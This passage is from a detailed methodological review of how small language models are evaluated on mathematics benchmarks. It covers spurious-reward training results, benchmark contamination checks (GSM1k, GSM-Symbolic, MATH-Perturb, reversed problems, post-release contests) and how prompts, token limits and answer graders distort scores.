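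Other results fit this explanation. Rewarding any answer in a box, right or wrong, raised the score by 13.8 points. Shao and colleagues' own post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, describes an irrelevant prompt that raised the untrained model's MATH-500 score by about 19 points. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the instruction-tuned version of the model, which had already been trained on the dialogue format, gained very little from the same training.

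Chandak, Goel and Prabhu criticise *Spurious Rewards* and similar work, arguing that if reinforcement learning improves reasoning, it should at least beat what the original model achieves with a few solved examples in the prompt, which needs no further training. Qwen Pilot (2026), a team at Alibaba, found that the answer format also affects training. Making a model write "Answer:" when it usually put answers in a box made its reasoning less stable.

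The format and contamination explanations can both be true. A poor prompt hides a model's ability to solve problems and its ability to recall answers, and format training can recover either ability. The gain on MATH-500 does not show how much came from solving and how much from recall.

### Later replies

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues tried random rewards with other reinforcement learning algorithms. RLOO and REBEL left performance flat, as expected, while GRPO and the related PPO could raise or lower it considerably. When they tested GRPO on a simple choice problem with no language model, it still drifted towards the options that were more likely at the start. This supports the idea that GRPO has a bias of its own, but does not show whether that bias brought out habits or memorised answers in Qwen.

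Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, question the role of clipping. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping never affected more than 0.2% of the words. They calculate that its contribution to the training signal was at least 17 times smaller than the rest. They found that random rewards often helped when clipping was off and could hurt when it was on, the reverse of what Shao and colleagues reported. Since both groups saw large differences between runs, neither result is secure.

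Chen and colleagues think that strong models benefit from random rewards because they already get most answers right. To support this, they suppose that n of the 16 answers to a problem are correct. With proper grading, the correct answers have a total advantage of n(16 − n)/16 over the group average, or 3 when n is 12. If a coin toss decides the grades, they lose all of this advantage on average, whatever the value of n. The calculation may help explain why a strong model's score fluctuates less during training, but not why it rises.

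Chen and colleagues' experiments are more persuasive. They used random rewards to train a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, which DeepSeek had already trained further on the outputs of its own reasoning model. With clipping off, its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, then collapsed around step 150 after training became unstable. The model also improved with clipping on. Gains from random rewards are therefore not unique to Qwen. Chen and colleagues conclude that contamination does not explain these gains, but this experiment cannot rule it out, because they also report signs that both the model's base and its teacher had seen MATH-500.

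*Probe with Participation Trophies* (October 2026) replaced the questions with meaningless sequences of tokens. It trained an OLMo 2 model on them with random rewards, both with and without an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The results of the two versions differed sharply, as they did for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. This suggests that the instruction alone can trigger useful behaviour, which random updates then strengthen. However, the instruction also told the model how to lay out its final answer, so the difference could also come from learning the answer format.

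Other studies have tried to predict which models benefit. *Mirage or Method?* finds that much depends on how well the model already fits the task before reinforcement learning, as measured by how often at least one of several attempts succeeds. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) treats the cause as an open question because the experiments differ in their prompts, clipping and models. The cause is most likely a mixture of format learning, existing habits and recall, in proportions that vary by model. Shao and colleagues had also become more cautious by early 2026, writing in the revised summary of their paper that such gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

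### Using a second model family and an unseen test

Anyone testing a training method should try it on at least two model families. If it adds 20 points to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and nothing to a Llama model of similar size, the gain probably depends on something in Qwen's pretraining. The families should have separate origins, so Qwen2.5-Math-7B and its descendant DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B count as one. A gain in both families is better evidence for the method, but it does not rule out contamination, because the training data for both may include the same public benchmark.

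The comparison therefore also needs a test that could not have been in any model's training data. Tu and colleagues recommend at least one benchmark whose questions the model cannot complete even when given most of the text. New arithmetic problems are the easiest to make, since a short program can generate several hundred after training has finished. The evaluator can adjust the number of steps until the baseline scores between 20% and 80%. Whole-number answers avoid the need for partial credit. Arithmetic alone is too narrow to represent competition mathematics, so new contest problems are also useful.

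The evaluator then compares the gain on the old benchmark with the gain on the new one, preferably in odds, since the tests will rarely be equally hard. If fine-tuning triples the odds of a correct answer on MATH-500 but barely changes them on new contest problems of similar difficulty, recall likely explains much of the MATH-500 gain. If the odds rise by about the same factor on both, contamination has probably done little to distort the comparison. The evaluator should also run each version with the prompt that suits it best, because otherwise the gain may only reflect the baseline's failure to use the answer format.

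The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends that developers of reinforcement learning methods also train a second copy of the model as a control, in the same way but with random rewards. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 29.1 points on MATH-500 with correct rewards and 21.4 with random ones, so only about 8 points depended on the rewards being correct. The control roughly doubles the compute needed for training. Each of Shao and colleagues' runs took about 24 hours on eight A100 graphics cards, but a model of 1 or 2 billion parameters should need much less.

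## Re-testing on new and altered problems

Generated arithmetic problems are new to every model, but they look so little like GSM8K or AIME problems that a lower score on them is hard to interpret. Problems that more closely resemble the original benchmark make a clearer test. Researchers have obtained these by writing new questions in the benchmark's style, altering its existing questions, and waiting for the next round of a contest.

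### New questions in the style of GSM8K

In 2024 the data-labelling company Scale AI spent about $180,000 on a replica of GSM8K called GSM1k, described in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024). People wrote the problems without help from any language model. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one with a set number of steps. A second person solved it without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded it if the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,419 remained after this check and 1,375 passed a final audit. Their answers tended to be slightly larger numbers than those in GSM8K, so the team removed another 170 problems to make the sizes more similar, leaving 1,205.

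People found GSM8K and GSM1k problems hard to tell apart and about equally difficult. Shown four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k, they picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems, so GSM1k may be a little easier. The team also compared the scores of models too old to have seen GSM8K, but that check is weak because the largest version of GPT-2 scored near zero on both tests (0.9% on one and 0.7% on the other).

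Zhang and colleagues ran 63 models on both tests. These are some of the small ones (scores in %):

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k |
|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL | 82.6 | 75.4 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6 | 50.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2 | 69.0 |
| Gemma 7B | 51.9 | 47.6 |
| Phi-3-mini (4k) | 78.8 | 74.8 |
| Phi-3-mini (128k) | 75.7 | 74.6 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 42.8 | 41.9 |
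| Gemma 2B (instruction-tuned) | 11.1 | 11.2 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL | 18.7 | 21.7 |

The largest drop was 8 points, according to the later version of the paper. A summary that Zhang and colleagues put on Scale's website in May 2024 gives 13. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on GSM1k than on GSM8K in almost every size and version, and the Yi, Gemma, Xwin and CodeLlama families did so less consistently. The strongest commercial models showed little or no drop.

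For a model that scores near 50%, the random error in the gap between the two tests is about 2 points, so a gap of less than 4 points could easily be chance. The two versions of Phi-3-mini, which differ mainly in context length, dropped by 4.0 and 1.1 points. A drop across a whole model family is much better evidence than a drop in one model.

The apparent gain for DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL is probably meaningless. The same model solved 37% of a set of the hardest MATH problems in a different project, described below, so it can surely solve more than 19% of grade-school problems. Its score was likely that low because the harness marked correct answers wrong if they were not in the expected format.

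Memorised questions explain only part of the drops. Zhang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.36 between the probability a model assigned to the text of the GSM8K test questions and the size of its drop. Math-Shepherd assigned the questions fairly low probability, but its score dropped by 7.2 points. The Llemma models, whose published training data contains a few GSM8K questions, assigned them high probability, but their scores hardly dropped. Developers can also overfit to a benchmark without training on its test questions, for example by training on very similar problems or by choosing whichever version of a model scores best on it.

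A drop in score does not mean that a model only repeats memorized answers. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved half of GSM1k, all of which was new to it. However, Scale promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025, so newer models may have trained on it. The new questions also copy the style of GSM8K, so a model with a narrow skill at GSM8K-like problems will do well on both.

### GSM-Symbolic and its critics

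Altering questions is cheaper than writing them, and it can show which kind of change causes trouble. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, a project at Apple, turned 100 GSM8K test questions into templates with blanks for names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times, which gave 50 sets of 100 questions. These are the scores of some small models on the original 100 questions and their averages over the 50 sets (in %):

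| Model | Originals | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 42.0 | 30.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B (instruction-tuned) | 87.0 | 79.1 |
| Mathstral 7B | 80.0 | 74.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 |

Changing only the names lowered accuracy less than changing the numbers did. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were matching patterns from their training data and were incapable of genuine logical reasoning. Two detailed replies dispute the paper's statistics.

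In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts), a reply to Mirzadeh and colleagues, Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov tested each of the 25 models separately. Three did significantly worse on the altered questions, one did significantly better, and 21 showed no significant difference. Two of the four significant results, Gemma 7B's 24-point drop and Llama 3 8B's 14-point gain, seem to come from copying errors in the results that Mirzadeh and colleagues published. In those results, Gemma 7B and its instruction-tuned version have exactly the same average and spread on the altered questions, although they scored 50% and 33% on the originals. The same is true of Llama 3 8B and its instruction-tuned version, which scored 61% and 74%. Across seven models chosen from separate families, Ivanova and colleagues did find some evidence of a general decline.

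Mirzadeh and colleagues also noted that scores varied widely between sets of 100 questions, by more than 12 points for Gemma 2 9B. But a model with a 79.1% chance of solving each question would have a standard deviation of √(0.791 × 0.209 / 100), or 4.1 points, by chance alone. The observed standard deviation was 3.0 points, probably smaller because some templates are always easy for a model and others always hard.

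In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under the critics' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. In their view, anyone who understands a question will answer every renamed version of it correctly, so any variation counts against a model. This is a reasonable standard for perfect reasoning, but it is less useful for deciding whether a GSM8K score is inflated, because a model that makes random errors on one question in five will make them on the old and new questions alike.

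The altered questions also contain larger numbers. The original version of the example question that Mirzadeh and colleagues print has a total of 62 toys, but their template draws the total from 100 to 500, so it can never produce the original. Ivanova and colleagues estimated how often two small models would get all three of that question's sums right. For Phi-3.5-mini, the estimate was 82.1% with the template's numbers and 86.6% with numbers closer to the original. That 4.5-point gap is close to the model's total drop of 5.9 points on the altered questions. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the gap was only 0.8 points.

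One template is weak evidence, and there is also evidence to the contrary. Mirzadeh and colleagues checked the calculations in Gemma 2 9B's written answers and found 98.9% correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the altered questions. If a typical answer needs four calculations and one mistake ruins it, arithmetic errors alone would lower the model's accuracy from 95.7% to 93.4%, a little over 2 points of its 8-point drop.

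The other reply covers more models. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 open-weight models and fitted this equation to each one's answers:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α + βV + δγ + u

Here p is the chance of a correct answer, V is 1 for an altered question and 0 for an original, and u adjusts for how hard each template is. γ measures the size of the numbers in a question as the sum of their base-10 logarithms. The question about Priya's honey uses 6, 8 and 5, so γ is log 240, or about 2.4. With 60 boxes of 80 jars, it would be about 4.4.

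Without the γ term, eight of the 20 models did significantly worse on the altered questions, but adding the term made the drop non-significant in four of them. Rewording the solved examples in the prompt also removed the drop in several models. Phi-2's drop disappeared when the model wrote a short program to do the arithmetic, which suggests that it could set up the problems but miscalculated. For Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral, Długosz and colleagues found no better explanation than patterns learned in training.

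A non-significant result does not show that there was no drop. The altered set has 5,000 questions, but there are only 100 originals to compare them with. At a score of 80%, the standard error on 100 questions is 4 points, so a real drop of 5 points would often go undetected. The original claim was still too strong for the data, but small models from 2023 and 2024 probably did lose a few points on altered questions, partly because of the arithmetic.

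### Irrelevant details

Mirzadeh and colleagues also made GSM-NoOp, which adds a remark to each question that should not affect the answer. In Priya's question, the remark might be that four of the jars are slightly smaller than the rest. She still takes in $225, but a model that subtracts the four jars will answer $205. Phi-3-mini's accuracy fell from 85.0% on the original questions to 18.0% on GSM-NoOp, Gemma 2 9B's from 87.0% to 22.3%, and Llama 3 8B Instruct's from 74.0% to 18.6%. Ivanova and colleagues confirmed that every model did significantly worse.

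However, a reader might reasonably think the added remark matters, since people rarely mention details for no reason. Apple did not release its questions with irrelevant remarks, so *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) describes a reconstruction. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 usable questions of this kind, but GPT-5.5 judged only 117 of the remarks truly irrelevant. On all 945 questions, the scores of GPT-4o and two Claude models dropped much as scores did in the original paper. On those 117, their scores dropped by at most 2 points, which is within sampling error.

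This is good evidence that ambiguity inflated the original drops, though it may overstate the effect, because a model chose which remarks to keep and may have discarded the ones that mislead models. When a second model judged the remarks, it kept 36% instead of 12%, and the drops were still indistinguishable from zero. None of the three models tested is a small open-weight model, so the experiment doesn't show how much of Phi-3-mini's 67-point drop came from reasonable readings of strange questions.

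### Human baselines and harder changes

Human scores on altered questions would show whether they are harder than the originals. Such scores are rare, but *GSM-Plus* (2024), which has eight altered versions of each GSM8K question, reports them. Three people answered 50 original questions and all their variants, and scored 96.8% on the originals and 98.8% on the variants. GPT-4's score fell from 93.3% to 85.6%, and CodeLlama-7B's from 25.3% to 15.1%.

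People scored close to perfect on both sets, so the baseline rules out badly broken variants but not somewhat harder ones. This is the same saturation problem that affects model scores.

*GSM-Plus* reports each drop in accuracy as a share of the original score. By that measure, CodeLlama-7B fell 41% and GPT-4 fell 8%, which makes small models look especially fragile. But altering the problems reduced GPT-4's odds of a correct answer more, by a factor of 2.3 compared with 1.9 for CodeLlama-7B. A low starting score makes a relative drop look large, so relative drops are a poor way to compare a weak model with a strong one, or a model before and after fine-tuning.

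*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) altered 279 level-5 problems, the hardest in MATH. Twelve PhD students wrote a simple version of each, which the original method still solves, and a hard version, in which a small change to the wording makes that method fail. In one original problem, three of ten people at a round table are picked at random, and the task is to find the chance that they sit side by side, which is 10/120, or 1/12. In the hard version, the three give talks in order, and each speaker after the first must sit next to the previous one. The person seated in the middle must then speak second, which happens in a third of the orders, so the answer is 1/36.

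| Model | Original | Simple change | Hard change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 58.8 | 51.6 | 27.2 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL | 37.3 | 33.3 | 13.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B (instruction-tuned) | 27.6 | 27.6 | 11.8 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 26.2 | 28.7 | 14.3 |

The hard versions need more advanced mathematics by design, so the large drops in the last column are weak evidence of memorisation. But Huang and colleagues found models applying the original method to altered problems where it no longer worked, which they blamed for 40% of the errors they inspected from OpenAI's o1-mini. In weaker models, ordinary mistakes such as bad algebra and missed cases were more prominent.

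The simple versions are more informative, especially when split by source. Of the 279 problems, 164 come from MATH's official training set and 115 from its test set. When the problems were altered, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fell from 45.1% to 35.4% on the training problems but rose from 24.4% to 26.1% on the test problems. MetaMath-13B, whose developers trained it on problems derived from the official training sets, is an extreme case. It scored 32.3% on the original training problems, 7.3% on their altered versions and 5.2% on the original test problems. Changing the numbers in a problem can clearly expose familiarity with specific problems. For most of the small models, though, scores on the test problems barely changed, which is mildly reassuring about MATH-500, a sample of that test set.

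### Reversed problems and other generators

Hand-made variants are slow to produce, and they become public too. *REVERSEMATH* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) automates the work by swapping the answer with one of the numbers in the question. In the reversed version of Priya's problem, she packs some boxes with 8 jars each, three jars break, and she sells the rest at $5 apiece for a total of $225. The question is now how many boxes she packed. The answer, 6, is already available because it was given in the original question.

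Some problems have more than one answer when reversed. The AIME-style question in the first section asked how many ordered pairs of integers have a least common multiple of 360, and the answer was 105. The reversed question would ask which number has 105 such pairs, but both 360 and 504 do. Zhao and colleagues therefore had a language model (Gemini 3 Flash) rewrite each problem and check that the new version has a single solution and does not reveal the answer.

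The results for small models show no consistent drop. In each cell the first score is for the original problems and the second for the reversed ones (in %):

| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.1 / 41.4 | 29.7 / 31.6 | 1.4 / 1.1 | 0.4 / 11.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.7 / 84.6 | 59.0 / 59.0 | 9.6 / 8.2 | 2.1 / 25.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.0 / 90.4 | 72.2 / 74.3 | 37.9 / 31.8 | 27.9 / 31.8 |
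| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 82.9 / 85.2 | 64.7 / 68.5 | 30.0 / 23.9 | 18.6 / 25.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 93.5 / 93.8 | 74.2 / 71.4 | 20.7 / 33.2 | 14.3 / 46.4 |

Zhao and colleagues partly attribute the big gains on AIME to low starting scores and the small number of problems. I suspect guessing matters more. Lucky guesses are rare on the original AIME, but reversed problems are easier to guess because their answers are numbers from the original questions, often something like 2, 3 or 10. Even Mistral 7B, which solved none of the original AIME 2025 problems, got 7.9% on the reversed ones.

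The reversed AIME 2024 and 2025 problems probably differ in difficulty, since Gemma 3 12B scored 13 points higher on the reversed 2025 set. This difference could explain why Qwen3-4B lost 6 points on the 2024 exam and gained 4 on the 2025 one, a pattern that might otherwise suggest contamination.

Several models scored about the same on MATH-500 after the problems were altered, even though they failed some problems they had solved before and solved others they had failed. The problems that a model solved only in the original form overlapped much more between models of the same family than between families. Shared training data is a plausible cause, because if difficulty alone were responsible, different families would fail similar problems.

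Generators such as MatheMagic and BeyondBench produce fresh problems each time the test runs, so they share the strength and the weakness of RandomCalculation.

### Contests held after a model's release

Problems from a new maths contest are unseen and of the right kind, and the organisers have already vetted them for originality. Balunovic and colleagues therefore built MathArena, which runs models on each contest within hours or days of its release, with four attempts per problem and each developer's recommended settings. The leaderboard flags any model released after the contest.

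Balunovic and colleagues also compared models' scores on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, using students' results to adjust for any difference in difficulty. For example, if a model scores 50% on AIME 2025, matching the cutoff for the top 5% of students, and that cutoff was 55% in 2024, the model should score about 55% on AIME 2024. A score of 70% would be 15 points higher than expected.

Most models scored 10 to 20 points too high on AIME 2024, and QwQ-Preview-32B scored nearly 60 points too high. The gap between 2024 and 2025 scores was much smaller on HMMT, a less famous contest that developers are less likely to train on.

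QwQ's result is hard to explain without contamination. The gaps of 10 to 20 points are weaker evidence, because a model that scores 50% on 30 problems has a standard error of about 9 points on each exam. Agreement among many models adds only limited support, since they all answered the same questions. If the 2024 exam contained problems that suit models better than students, every model's score would be too high. Contamination is still probably the main cause, because the HMMT comparison and the partial-prompt probe both point to it.

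New contests can also include problems similar to ones already online. Balunovic and colleagues searched the web for the 2025 problems and found similar versions of 8 of the 30 AIME problems and one HMMT problem. They judged that these were mostly easy and did not affect the overall results. That is reasonable for models that solve nearly all the easy problems anyway. But for a small model that solves five of the 30 problems, the easy ones may make up most of its score, so it is worth searching for problems with similar versions online and also reporting the score without them.

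### Comparing the dates

A contest is new to a model if it took place after the last training data went in. Outsiders rarely know that date, but it can't be later than the release of the weights. AIME and HMMT take place in February, the Brown University contest BRUMO in April, and several smaller university contests in November. Qwen2.5 came out in September 2024, so AIME 2025 and AIME 2026 are both new to it. Qwen3 came out in April 2025, so only AIME 2026 can be assumed new to it.

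A knowledge cutoff in a model's documentation is less reliable than a release date, because it often describes only pretraining, and the fine-tuning data may be newer. The upload history of the weights is also useful, since developers sometimes replace them without changing the model's name. If a developer announces a new model together with its AIME 2026 score, the model was almost certainly released after the contest. The score may be honest, but the dates can't rule out that the model was trained on the contest problems.

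For a fine-tuned model, the evaluator needs the dates of both the original model and the fine-tuning data. In one test of a training method on AIME 2026, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 5.3% to 17.8%. The exam's questions cannot have affected the starting score, because the weights are more than a year older than the exam. The same is true of the final score only if the training problems also predate February 2026, or if someone has searched them and found none of the exam's questions. The gain amounts to fewer than four extra problems out of 30, from a starting score near zero, so a similar gain on a second new contest would make the result much more convincing.

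### Reading a drop in two conditions

The previous section recommended comparing how much fine-tuning raises a model's score on an old test and on a new one. This is equivalent to comparing the drop in score from the old test to the new one before and after fine-tuning. The drop is b₁ + d₁ before fine-tuning and b₂ + d₂ after it, where b is the bias from seen questions and d is any difference in difficulty between the tests.

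Suppose the model scores 60% on the old test and 50% on the new one before fine-tuning, and 70% and 60% after it. Both versions score 10 points lower on the new test. The old scores may be too high, or the new test may be harder, but fine-tuning adds 10 points on either test, so the comparison between the two versions still holds. If the fine-tuned model instead scores 72% and 52%, it gains 12 points on the old test but only 2 on the new one. Most of the improvement is then specific to the old questions, whether through recall, training on close copies or practice with their format.

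Two models can lose different numbers of points on a harder test even when nothing is wrong with either score. If a new test divides every model's odds of a correct answer by 2.25, a model at 90% falls 10 points to 80%, while a model at 50% falls 19 points to 31%. Comparing odds, as recommended earlier, avoids mistaking this difference for a problem with the scores.

A difference between two drops also has to be fairly large to be meaningful, because it combines the random errors of four scores. For scores near 50% on GSM8K and GSM1k, the random error is about 2.8 points, so a difference of up to 5 or 6 points could be chance. Answering the same questions in both conditions reduces this error somewhat, but the 2-to-4-point distortions that Kocyigit and Yildirim produced by planting GSM8K questions in the training data could still go undetected.

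## Setting the prompt, the length limit and the grader

Ordinary harness settings can shift a score by 20 points or more, far more than the planted GSM8K questions did, and often for only one of the two conditions. In a mathematics run, the evaluator chooses how to present the question, how long the answer may be, and how a program finds and checks it.

### The prompt

A harness can send a model the question about Priya's honey as bare text, or wrap it in the model's chat template, which adds markers that open and close the user's turn and a marker that opens the model's reply. It can also add an instruction inside the template, such as "Reason step by step and put your final answer in a box".

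A base model's training data contains many bare questions but few chat-template markers. An instruction-tuned model is trained to answer when the prompt includes those markers. Without them, it may continue the prompt with more questions, as if writing a worksheet.

Hochlehnert and colleagues compared these three forms on small models. Scores were highest with the template and a mathematics instruction together, and they fell without the template, particularly for instruction-tuned models. Wu and colleagues ran MATH-500 at temperature 0 with plain text and again with the template (scores in %):

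| Model | Plain text | Chat template |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | 67.6 | 40.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 72.8 | 72.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (base) | 72.2 | 50.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 83.6 | 82.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 43.6 | 38.8 |

Instruction tuning appears to add 32 points to Qwen2.5-7B's score when both versions get the template, but only 5 when both get plain text. For the mathematics model, the gains are 32 and 11 points. Most of each 32-point gain arises because the base model scores poorly in an unfamiliar format, which also inflated the gains from random rewards described earlier.

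The instruction-tuned models in the table scored no lower without their template, which seems to contradict Hochlehnert and colleagues' findings. The results probably differ because Hochlehnert and colleagues mostly studied reasoning models, in which the template triggers a long chain of thought. Wu and colleagues' results for the newer Qwen3 family fit this explanation. With plain-text prompts, Qwen3-4B scored 58.4% on MATH-500, well below its own base model at 68.0%, and Qwen3-8B scored 62.6% against 70.8%. In Vollmer's runs, Qwen3-4B scored 88.0%. Some of that 30-point gap may come from Wu and colleagues' limit of 4,096 tokens per answer.

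Giving both conditions the same prompt can therefore be unfair. Plain text can make fine-tuning look harmful, and the template can make it look far more useful than it was. It is safer to test both conditions with both forms, report all four scores, and compare each condition's best score. However, picking the best of several prompts favors scores that are high by chance. If four prompts are equally good, the highest of their scores will be about one standard error too high on average. The evaluator can avoid this bias by choosing the prompt on other problems, such as GSM8K's training questions, and by trying the same number of prompts for each condition.

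The template needs particular care in a comparison of thinking on and off, because in many models the switch is part of the template. A harness that omits the template or uses an old version can run the wrong condition without an error message. Printing the exact text sent to the model for one question in each condition takes a minute and catches most of these mistakes.

### Rewording the prompt

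Smaller changes to the prompt seem to matter little for large reasoning models. NVIDIA tested three models of about 20 to 30 billion parameters on four benchmarks, with a set of prompts for each benchmark that varied the wording, the amount of instruction, the position of the problem and the answer format. It averaged each prompt's scores over eight seeds, and the standard deviation of those averages was between 0.3 and 1.9 points. On a collection of AIME and HMMT problems from 2024 and 2025, the standard deviation was 0.5 for Qwen3-30B-A3B, 0.8 for NVIDIA's model and 1.1 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B.

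Chance probably explains a good part of these figures. The collection has 256 problems, so eight seeds give about 2,050 attempts, and a score near 90% then has a random error of up to 0.7 points. NVIDIA had also trained its model on science questions in varied prompts and formats to make it less sensitive to them, so other models' scores may vary more.

Small models' scores seem to vary more with the prompt. Karmakar and Chatterjee measured the gap between scores on the best and worst of four prompts for ten instruction-tuned models with 1.0 to 7.6 billion parameters. The median gap was about 10 points on ARC-Challenge and 11 on MMLU-Pro. The gap between the highest and lowest of four values is typically about twice their standard deviation, so these gaps correspond to a standard deviation of about 5 points, several times NVIDIA's figures. Within this size range, larger models' scores did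 not reliably vary less than those of smaller models.

Karmakar and Chatterjee ran each prompt once on 500 questions, so more of their gap is due to chance than in the other measurement. They also allowed only 32 tokens for most answers. This probably explains why a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model had by far the largest gap on ARC-Challenge, 57 points, since a reasoning model can hardly begin its chain of thought in 32 tokens. Placing the instruction before the text instead of next to the question lowered scores by 6 to 47 points when the task was to classify a single sentence, but it moved scores on the two reasoning benchmarks by about 6 points at most, which is reassuring for mathematics.

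Neither project tested small models on GSM8K, MATH or AIME. The closest evidence comes from *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (Manik and Wang, 2026), which tested seven open models on each question alone, with a request for a chain of thought, and with that request plus worked examples. Gemma 4 E4B, with 8 billion parameters, scored 79.0%, 79.0% and 75.2% on GSM8K. On the 238 MATH-500 problems of levels 1 to 3, it scored 63.0%, 66.8% and 69.3%. The standard deviations across the three prompts are about 2 points on GSM8K and 3 on MATH-500, no more than chance could produce with 238 problems. Still, the prompt with worked examples was the worst on GSM8K and the best on MATH-500, so a prompt that suits one test may not suit the other.

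### The length limit

Every harness stops a model after a set number of tokens, and a correct solution cut off just before its last line usually scores zero. Hochlehnert and colleagues lowered the limit step by step for DeepScaleR-1.5B and for DeepSeek's distilled models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Accuracy fell by amounts that depended on the model and the test, and it fell most on problems that need long solutions.

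With thinking on, Vollmer's Logos model wrote AIME answers with a median length of 23,400 tokens. A limit of 23,400 tokens would truncate half of those attempts, so the score could not exceed 50%, compared with 67.5% without truncation. The limit would hardly affect the much shorter answers with thinking off, so the measured gain from thinking would drop from 61 points to 43 or fewer. Any limit penalises the condition that writes more, which in comparisons of small models is usually the one with thinking on or with more reasoning training.

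Manik and Wang set tight limits on answer length, 512 tokens on GSM8K and 1,024 on MATH. With worked examples in the prompt, Gemma 4 E2B scored 71.0% on GSM8K and 68.9% on the three easiest levels of MATH-500. In Vollmer's runs, which repeated every truncated answer with a higher token limit, the same model scored 90.8% on GSM8K and 86.0% on all five levels of MATH-500. The two harnesses also differ in other ways, but the token limits are the most obvious reason for such large gaps.

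Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning, which has 14 billion parameters, did far worse under the same limits. It scored between 0.8% and 4.2% on GSM8K, and the harness found no final answer in 96% to 98% of its responses. Manik and Wang describe this mainly as a failure to produce answers in the expected format, but the 512-token limit is a simpler explanation. The average response was about 2,000 characters long, or roughly 500 tokens of English, so nearly all the responses must have been close to the limit when they ended.

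Raising the length limit will not make every truncated answer correct. In Hochlehnert and colleagues' runs, answers that approached 32,000 tokens were almost always wrong. Long answers that finished normally were also wrong more often than short ones, especially beyond 10,000 tokens. Hard problems produce long answers, and some models get stuck repeating themselves. Karmakar and Chatterjee found Qwen2.5-7B repeating a single letter until it ran out of tokens.

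The share of truncated answers sets bounds on the damage. Let s be a model's score and t the share of its attempts that the harness truncated and marked wrong. Without a limit, the score would lie between s and s + t. For two conditions, the true gain lies between

s₂ − s₁ − t₁ and s₂ − s₁ + t₂.

Suppose a model's score rises from 50% to 58% after fine-tuning, with 12% of answers truncated before and 3% after. The true gain could be anywhere from −4 to +11 points, so the 8-point gain may come entirely from shorter answers. If only 2% had been truncated before, the true gain would be at least 6 points. If the range includes zero, the evaluator should rerun the truncated attempts with a higher length limit.

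Fine-tuning can deliberately change the length of a model's answers. For example, researchers trained the L1 models from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B to write shorter answers. With a limit of 32,768 tokens, one L1 model scored 24.4% on AIME 2024 against 28.7% for the original, a difference within the random error. A tight limit would truncate the original's answers more often and could put the L1 model clearly ahead.

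Some length limits come from the model's architecture. Hochlehnert and colleagues allowed Qwen2.5-Math models only 4,096 tokens for this reason, and allowed the other models 32,768. It is fair for a model to lose points because it cannot handle longer texts, provided this is reported. It is also fair to test how well a model answers within a fixed token limit, particularly if it was trained to do so. NVIDIA cut the reasoning short in 3% of its model's training examples and followed it with the original answer, so that the model would learn to answer when its thinking was cut off. A model without such training may not have given an answer by that point.

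### The grader

A grading program has to find the final answer in the output, convert it into a form that a computer can compare, and compare it with the reference answer. Each step can fail, as in these invented cases:

| Reference answer | Model's answer | Possible grading error |
|---|---|---|
| 225 | "She takes in $225 for the 45 jars" | A rule that picks the last number finds 45 |
| 1/5 | 0.2 | A comparison of the two texts marks it wrong |
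| 7,500 | 7500 | The program splits the reference at the comma into 7 and 500 |
| (x − 1)(x + 1) | x² − 1 | An algebraic comparison accepts an answer that the model was supposed to factorise |

The last error gives a point to a model that did not do what the question asked. The others mark correct answers wrong, and are probably more common because a correct answer can be written in many ways.

Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend a grader that tests whether two expressions are mathematically equal, instead of one that matches text. Math-Verify, an open-source library from Hugging Face, is a common choice. It searches the output for an answer, preferring a boxed one, and converts both that answer and the reference answer into objects in SymPy, a Python library for algebra. It then checks whether the two objects are equal, numerically or symbolically. This check treats 0.2 and 1/5 as equal,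 but it cannot correct the result if the search picked out the wrong expression.

Balunovic and colleagues decided that a fairly accurate grader was not good enough for MathArena because the contests are so small. On a 30-question AIME, one problem that the grader always gets wrong lowers the score by 3.3 points. They wrote a program that converts answers, including fractions, lists and roots, into SymPy expressions. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, separately checks whether the final answer means the same as the reference. If the two results differ, a person reads the response and corrects the program where necessary.

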